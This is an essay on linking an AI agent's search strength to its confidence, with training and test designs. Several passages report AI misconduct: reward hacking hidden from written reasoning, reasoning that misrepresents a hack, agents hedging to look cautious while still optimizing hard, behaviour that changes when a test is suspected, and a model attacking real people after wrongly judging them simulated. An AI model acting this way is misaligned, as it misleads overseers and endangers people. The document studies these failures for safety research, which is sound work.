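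In both systems, an outside program triggers deferral by comparing a number with a threshold, much as Che and colleagues recommend, so the agent itself does not learn to defer. The threshold is easy to inspect and change. But the agent still either acts or defers, and scaling optimization strength with confidence requires levels in between.

### A training objective for softer search

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed an objective that could train a planner to search at a chosen strength. Let γ be the reference policy, p the planner's distribution over plans, and L(x) a number that expresses how acceptable plan x is. Training maximizes

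average of log L(x) under p − KL(p, γ)

The best p gives each plan a probability proportional to γ(x) × L(x). The algebra is the same as for the adversary in Hahami and colleagues' work on uncertain rewards.

If L is 1 for plans above a cutoff score and 0 for the rest, the result is a quantilizer. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which would break training, so Gillen suggests a smooth step instead. Ordinary RLHF optimizes an objective of the same form with L = exp(reward/β), so developers could reuse much of their existing software. However, the exponential keeps growing with the score, while the smooth step levels off. This example uses a cutoff of 0.7, a smooth step of width 0.05 and, for RLHF, β = 0.05.

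| Plan | Score | Reference policy | Sharp step | Smooth step | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.50 | 30% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| C | 0.80 | 15% | 75% | 71% | 13% |
| D | 0.95 | 5% | 25% | 27% | 87% |

If D's high score is an error, the smooth step does less damage than RLHF because it makes D only about five times as likely as before, rather than 17 times. A larger β would restrain RLHF too, but no β sets a fixed cap that holds however high a mistaken score is.

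Confidence affects the agent's actions through L, which Gillen would calculate from the max-min problem described earlier. The toy example did this by comparing all 40 plans at once. A language model would need a quick estimate of L for one plan at a time, and Gillen asked readers for suggestions. A reply to *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* adds that almost any way of restraining a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem. The existence of such a problem is therefore a weak argument for a particular L, and designers still have to decide which errors to guard against.

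### What an environment for the full coupling would need

A designer can write the link between confidence and search as a formula, as UNIQ does, but an agent can learn that link only if training rewards it for searching hard in some situations and gently in others. The closest experiments are much smaller, such as one that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dice and coin cases.

Suppose an agent's world model is good in some training episodes and poor in others, and the agent's success rate depends on how many plans it compares.

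| Plans compared | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 75% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 30% |

If half the episodes have a good world model, an agent that always compares the same number of plans does best with 100, and succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that could tell the models apart would compare 1,000 plans with the good one and 10 with the poor one, and succeed 70% of the time. But if 90% of episodes have a good model, always comparing 1,000 plans succeeds 79.5% of the time and adapting succeeds only 82% of the time, so training would give the agent little incentive to learn to adjust the number of plans to its confidence. Trainers therefore have to include many poor models, and give the agent evidence about each one, such as a record of its past predictions and what happened.

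The poor models should also fail for natural reasons, such as having too little data or leaving out something important. An agent trained on models with artificial noise might just learn to recognize the noise. The results on factual questions suggest that such a skill may generalize only narrowly.

Stakes also need to vary during training, though they affect how hard the agent should search only in some tasks. If a plan simply succeeds or fails, the number of plans the agent should consider to maximize its chance of success is the same however bad failure is, and the stakes determine only whether it should act at all. Stakes affect search strength when a harder search offers larger gains but also larger risks. Suppose a gentle search earns 1 point with 90% probability, a hard search earns 2 points with 70% probability, and a failure loses F points in either case. The hard search is better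 on average if F is below 2.5. An agent that always trained with F = 1 would learn to search hard and might continue to do so when F was 100.

Finally, the reward must depend on the actual outcome of the agent's plan. If the agent's own model supplied the reward, comparing more plans would always appear to help. Trainers can easily measure outcomes in a simulator that the agent doesn't control, but they can't easily measure the outcome of a ten-year business plan.

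The lessons from abstention probably also apply to search strength. If the agent chooses its own strength, a run of bad results with poor world models could teach it to search weakly everywhere, and it would then rarely discover that strong search works when its model is good. A safer design would have the agent report, for each strength, how likely its best plan is to succeed. The trainer would execute plans found at randomly chosen strengths and score the reports with a proper scoring rule, and a program outside the agent would later use the reports to set the strength. This would train the agent's confidence on plans selected by search, where ordinary calibration tends to fail.

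### Learning to look cautious

If trainers also reward signs of caution, such as hedged wording or written statements of uncertainty, an agent could learn to hedge more and search just as hard. Che and colleagues point out that their guarantee weakens if a language model grades the answers and gives credit for hedging.

Google has measured something similar with reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to get a good grade. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If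 those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded the problem was shrinking. Google's run concerned shortcuts rather than search strength, but an agent would have the same incentive if trainers penalized it for writing that it had compared thousands of plans.

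A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding one led a model to hack while its written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps honest reasoning about a hack is unusual under the reference model, so the penalty discourages that reasoning more than it discourages the hack. This is a concern for Gillen's objective, which also contains a KL term. Gillen warned that a model trained on this objective might pretend to optimize less strongly than it does.

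Trainers can avoid part of the problem by basing rewards on results and having an outside program limit how many plans the agent may submit for scoring. But the program can't count the plans that the agent compares inside its network before it produces any output.

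## How could the coupling be verified, and what have tests shown?

To verify the coupling, testers have to infer an agent's optimization strength from its behavior, measure its confidence, and check how well calibrated that confidence is. They also have to test whether changing the agent's confidence changes its optimization strength. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because something else, such as a harder task, may affect both.

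*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way through grids of walls to a goal. On larger and more cluttered grids, the model chose the best move less often, and its moves became more random and further from the best policy. The difficulty of the grids is enough to explain this change, but a tester who looked only at the randomness might have mistaken it for restraint.

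One way to separate ability from effort is to compare an agent with its own best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model measures some blocks with a noisy instrument and then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. If random choices average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring single blocks implies that it could reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16 cm, then its goal-directedness is 0.5. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements. But deliberate restraint and carelessness would both produce a low score, so the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

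### Raising the cost of a mistake

A simpler question is whether language models act on the confidence they state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a method called RiskEval. The prompt sets a score of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with λ as high as 100. As with the threshold rewards used in training, a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

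Ten models were given questions from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. As the penalty rose, the models hardly changed their stated confidence or how often they answered. This table shows five of the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ. A model that always abstained would score 0, and one that was always wrong would score close to −1.

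| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score | Score if the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5 nano's average confidence in its answers was about 50%, yet it answered most questions that required at least 91% confidence. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to any model.

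At penalties of 5 or less, the models' decisions fitted their confidence well, but this is weak evidence that they were using it. A model that always answers and always states 85% confidence makes the right decision for every penalty λ up to about 5.7 and the wrong one above that. A test that used only one low penalty would give it a perfect score for consistency, even though neither the penalty nor its confidence affected its decisions.

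The last column gives the scores when a program ignores the model's own decision and applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. This helped all ten models, but on Humanity's Last Exam they all still scored below 0, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Their confidence there was far too high. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, stated 91% on average and had a calibration error of 84 points. Applying the threshold corrected how the models used their confidence on this test, but not their overconfidence. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was only 9 points, and applying the threshold raised its average score over all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320.

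Both versions of the prompt told the model to provide its best answer, which may have encouraged it to answer. The penalty was only a number in the prompt, so losing 100 points had no consequence for the model. Wang and colleagues add that stated confidence may not capture a model's real uncertainty. The main limitation for testing the coupling is that they varied the stakes but not the model's knowledge, whereas the coupling concerns changes in an agent's knowledge when the stakes stay the same.

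### A panel of invented figures

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) changed the evidence instead. He asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web for information up to the present, or decline on the grounds that nobody can know. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

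The models committed in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel visibly belonged to a different company, the rate fell to 3.5%. The probabilities moved much less, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% with the question alone to 7.7 points with the full panel.

Aggarwal then tested whether the figures had to be true, using 24 market events.

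| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| A short panel with a price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| The full panel | 37.6% |
| The full panel with indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| The full panel with every figure from another date | 36.8% |

Invented evidence therefore had as much effect as real evidence. The models could read the panels accurately. When a question could be answered from the figures, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they almost always answered, and 99.9% of their answers were right. They could also recognize an unpredictable question if asked to. Telling them to decide first whether the answer was knowable reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

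The 54.0% rate overstates the problem, because Aggarwal's definition counts even a 52% chance of a rise as a commitment, though that is barely more than an even chance. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls to 7.5%. About six in seven of the commitments were therefore within 15 points of 50%.

Results also differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4% of cases with the short panel, 63% with the full one and 71% with the false indicators, and two other Claude models showed the same pattern more weakly. Four models never committed, although one of these gave unreadable output three-quarters of the time. Three others nearly always committed, whichever panel they saw. Aggarwal worked alone and chose the margin for treating real and invented panels as equivalent after seeing the result, so another team should repeat the experiment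 before anyone relies on it.

A further run suggests that the models' confidence may have played a larger part than the small change in their probabilities implies. When seven models saw cryptocurrency panels with 0, 2, 4 or 7 indicators, their commitment rates were 0%, 5.4%, 32.1% and 50.0%, respectively. Their ratings of their own predictive edge also rose, from 2.0 to 14.1. Some models may have acted appropriately on their confidence, which a useless panel had raised.

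The uncertainty in these questions is also mostly aleatoric. The experiment therefore tests whether a model declines a bet that nobody can judge, rather than whether it searches less hard because its world model is poor.

### Teaching a small model to decline

Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Each of these was paired with a case in which the panel was enough to answer the question, so the model couldn't succeed just by declining whenever it saw a panel.

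After training, the model committed to an answer on none of the 40 share-price questions, with or without a panel, and it still answered the questions it could answer. With only 40 questions, the true rate of committing could be as high as 8.8%. When given two past prices, the model requested a web search in 27 of the 40 cases. A search is harmless but can't reveal a future price.

A model could have got a perfect score in the tests on cryptocurrency, sport and weather just by looking for the word "will", which appeared in every unknowable question and no answerable one. To rule out this explanation, Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions. They included answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unknowable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The trained model declined all 54 unknowable questions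 about the present and none of the 48 answerable questions about the future.

The training failed when the required output format left no room for reasoning. The model wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% across training runs to 46–78%. On unknowable questions, it mostly asked for pointless searches. But one run of a variant trained on 516 cases committed to an answer on all 48 questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

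The training also worsened the model's calibration. Every training answer gave a probability of either 10% or 90%, and in the rigid format the model stated 84% confidence on average but was right 57% of the time.

### Beliefs and moves in a gridworld

When an agent makes a bad move, it may have misjudged its situation, or it may have judged it well and acted badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, divide the expected loss from a move into two parts:

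expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The belief–action gap is how much worse the agent's move is than the best move given its beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much more the agent could expect to earn if it knew its exact situation before choosing.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance it is in room A and a 40% chance it is in room B. Going left is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 4 in A and 8 in B. Given these beliefs, the expected value is 6 for going left and 5.6 for going right. An agent that knew which room it was in would earn 9.2 on average. If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 3.6, of which 0.4 is the belief–action gap and 3.2 is the value of perfect information.

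Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each situation. Then they compared moves the model had to make immediately with those it made after reasoning.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
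|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the estimated beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become more spread out (higher in entropy). This would mean that reasoning helped the model act on its beliefs about its location without making them more certain.

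But the inferred values are a weak basis for this conclusion. In situations left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four directions would get 25% right. Values that describe the moves better also make them look more consistent, so the better fit may explain part of the fall in the gap. In a separate test with a different grid, the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when the researchers replaced the model's own moves with the best ones. The method can therefore work, but it describes this model's behaviour poorly.

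In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. This is more direct evidence, but three cases are very few, and a model may work out something when asked that it hadn't used when it moved.

None of these three studies tests the coupling, because none measured how hard an agent searched. They compare confidence or beliefs with a single choice, such as whether to answer or which way to move. UNIQ comes closer, but its formula imposes the link between uncertainty and optimization strength, so its results can't show whether an agent that chooses its own strength would respond to its confidence.

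### A dose-response test

Testers could vary the unreliability of an agent's world model, much as pharmacologists often vary a drug's dose to see whether the effect grows with it. Suppose an agent manages a simulated warehouse and plans with a world model that the testers supply. The testers train four versions of the model, on 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 records. Before each task, the agent sees 50 past predictions from the version it will use and what happened in each case. The reward for success and the penalty for failure stay the same throughout.

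The testers first need to find out how hard the agent should search. With each version, they make the agent compare 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans, and record its confidence in the winning plans and how often those plans succeed. Then they let the agent choose its own optimization strength. The results might look like this, with strength in bits.

| Records used for training | Share of a predicted difference that is real | Best strength in the forced runs | Choice of a coupled agent | Choice of an uncoupled agent |
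|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 5.2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 8.3 |

Even the pattern in the fourth column could have another cause, because planning with a poor model may be harder. The testers should therefore also change the agent's confidence without changing its model. They could keep the version trained on 100 records but show it a false history in which 45 of its 50 predictions were right. A coupled agent would search harder and fail more often as a result. If the false history made no difference, the agent's strength would depend on something other than its confidence in the model.

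### Measuring the strength

KL divergence from a reference policy is hard to measure directly in a language model. Arghal and colleagues found that after the model had reasoned, it gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, however uncertain the choice had been, so they counted how often each action occurred over repeated runs. In the warehouse, testers could sort plans into 16 types, run each problem 100 times, and compare the frequencies with those of the reference policy. If the reference frequencies were known, sampling error would add only about 0.1 bits to the estimate on average. The result would be a lower limit on the divergence because it misses any selection among plans of the same type.

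Arghal and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 1 bit, to measure how far the agent was from the best policy. On that scale, a quantilizer that applies 5 bits of selection would be 0.90 bits from its reference policy, and one that applies 10 bits would be 0.99 bits away, so a test using this measure could easily miss the difference.

Testers can also use the rank of the final plan. They draw 1,000 plans from the reference policy, score them all with the agent's world model, and count how many score higher than the agent's plan. If about 10 do, the plan is in the top 1%, which corresponds to about 6.6 bits. An agent that copied the reference policy would still get 1.4 bits on average, because its plans would sometimes rank high by chance. The testers therefore subtract that amount. The measure needs only the final plan, so it also detects search inside the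 network.

Divergence and rank can indicate different optimization strengths. Suppose an agent always picks from the safest 1% of plans, and safety is unrelated to the predicted score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.6 bits, but its plans rank no higher than the reference policy's. The agent has become more cautious but is not searching any less hard, so a tester who recorded only the rank would mistake its caution for the coupling.

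A poor world model may also predict smaller differences between plans, which leaves less to gain by searching. Everitt and colleagues' measure can correct for this if we use the reference policy in place of random choice and treat the forced search over 1,000 plans as full use of the agent's abilities. Suppose the reference policy's plans have an average predicted score of 40, the agent's own plan scores 50 and the forced search reaches 80. The agent has then gained 10 of the 40 predicted points available, or a quarter.

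The testers should record how many steps the agent takes before it checks the world again, since a longer plan depends more on the model. They should also count irreversible actions, such as throwing away stock, as a measure of mildness rather than search strength.

The length of the agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for any of these. In the gridworld, Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, with around 500 tokens left, so an agent could cut its reasoning in half without considering fewer options.

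### Controls

The testers could create a counterpart to Aggarwal's answerable questions by training the warehouse model on many records for the west side and few for the east side. A coupled agent would search hard in the west and gently in the east. An agent that searched gently on both sides would instead have learned to be cautious whenever it saw a bad prediction.

Placebo evidence would show whether the agent responds to information or to its appearance. Testers could add a professional-looking technical report that contains nothing about the model's accuracy. The agent's strength should then change by less than a small threshold, perhaps half a bit, set before the testers see any results. They could also rotate or mirror the warehouse. A change in strength would then mean that the agent was responding to the layout. Arghal and colleagues made such changes to their grids and found no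 significant effect on the agent's behaviour.

The test should also report how well trivial strategies do, such as always comparing 1,000 plans, always comparing 10, or searching gently if the history contains even one error. Before training his small model, Aggarwal set a target of +42 on a measure of truthful behaviour, but he later calculated that the trivial strategy of declining every question would score +50.

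Finally, the testers should repeat everything in domains that the agent never trained on, such as school timetables and laboratory schedules, and with output formats that do and don't leave room for reasoning. If an agent's strength varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3 bits, the testers need about 140 episodes at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-bit difference between two doses. Four doses, three domains and two formats then require a manageable 3,360 episodes, not counting the forced runs and the controls.

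### Stakes too high to stage

If the agent passes and none of the 3,360 episodes ends in a catastrophe, the testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of catastrophes in such tasks is below about 1 in 1,100. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million episodes without a catastrophe.

Another problem is that a simulated catastrophe harms nobody, and running more episodes wouldn't change that. RiskEval's penalties were only numbers, so the models' indifference to them may be weak evidence of how they would treat a real loss. A perfect response to the penalties would be weak evidence for the same reason. Testers can raise the simulated stakes step by step and see whether the agent becomes more restrained, but they would still have to assume that the trend continues at stakes they can't test.

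### When a model suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of its models' internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

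A test can make the coupling look strong when it is almost absent in real use, if the agent can recognize tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose an agent with a poor world model reduces its search by 6 bits when it suspects a test, and not at all otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test episodes and 5% of real tasks, testers will measure an average reduction of 5.4 bits, but the average in real use will be 0.3 bits.

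Testers could estimate how much suspecting a test affects the agent's behavior by giving it the same problems with more and fewer signs of a test. If it responded much more strongly to a poor model when the signs were obvious, they would know not to trust the main result. But if the agent suspected a test every time, testers would learn nothing from the comparison. This may be hard to avoid in the warehouse setup, because being given four versions of the same world model, some of them strangely bad, could itself make the agent suspicious.

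Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make an agent less careful. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

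They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. This also means that testers of the coupling should check what the agent believes about the stakes as well as about its world model. An agent that correctly searches less hard when a mistake would hurt someone will lose that restraint if it wrongly concludes that nobody could be hurt.
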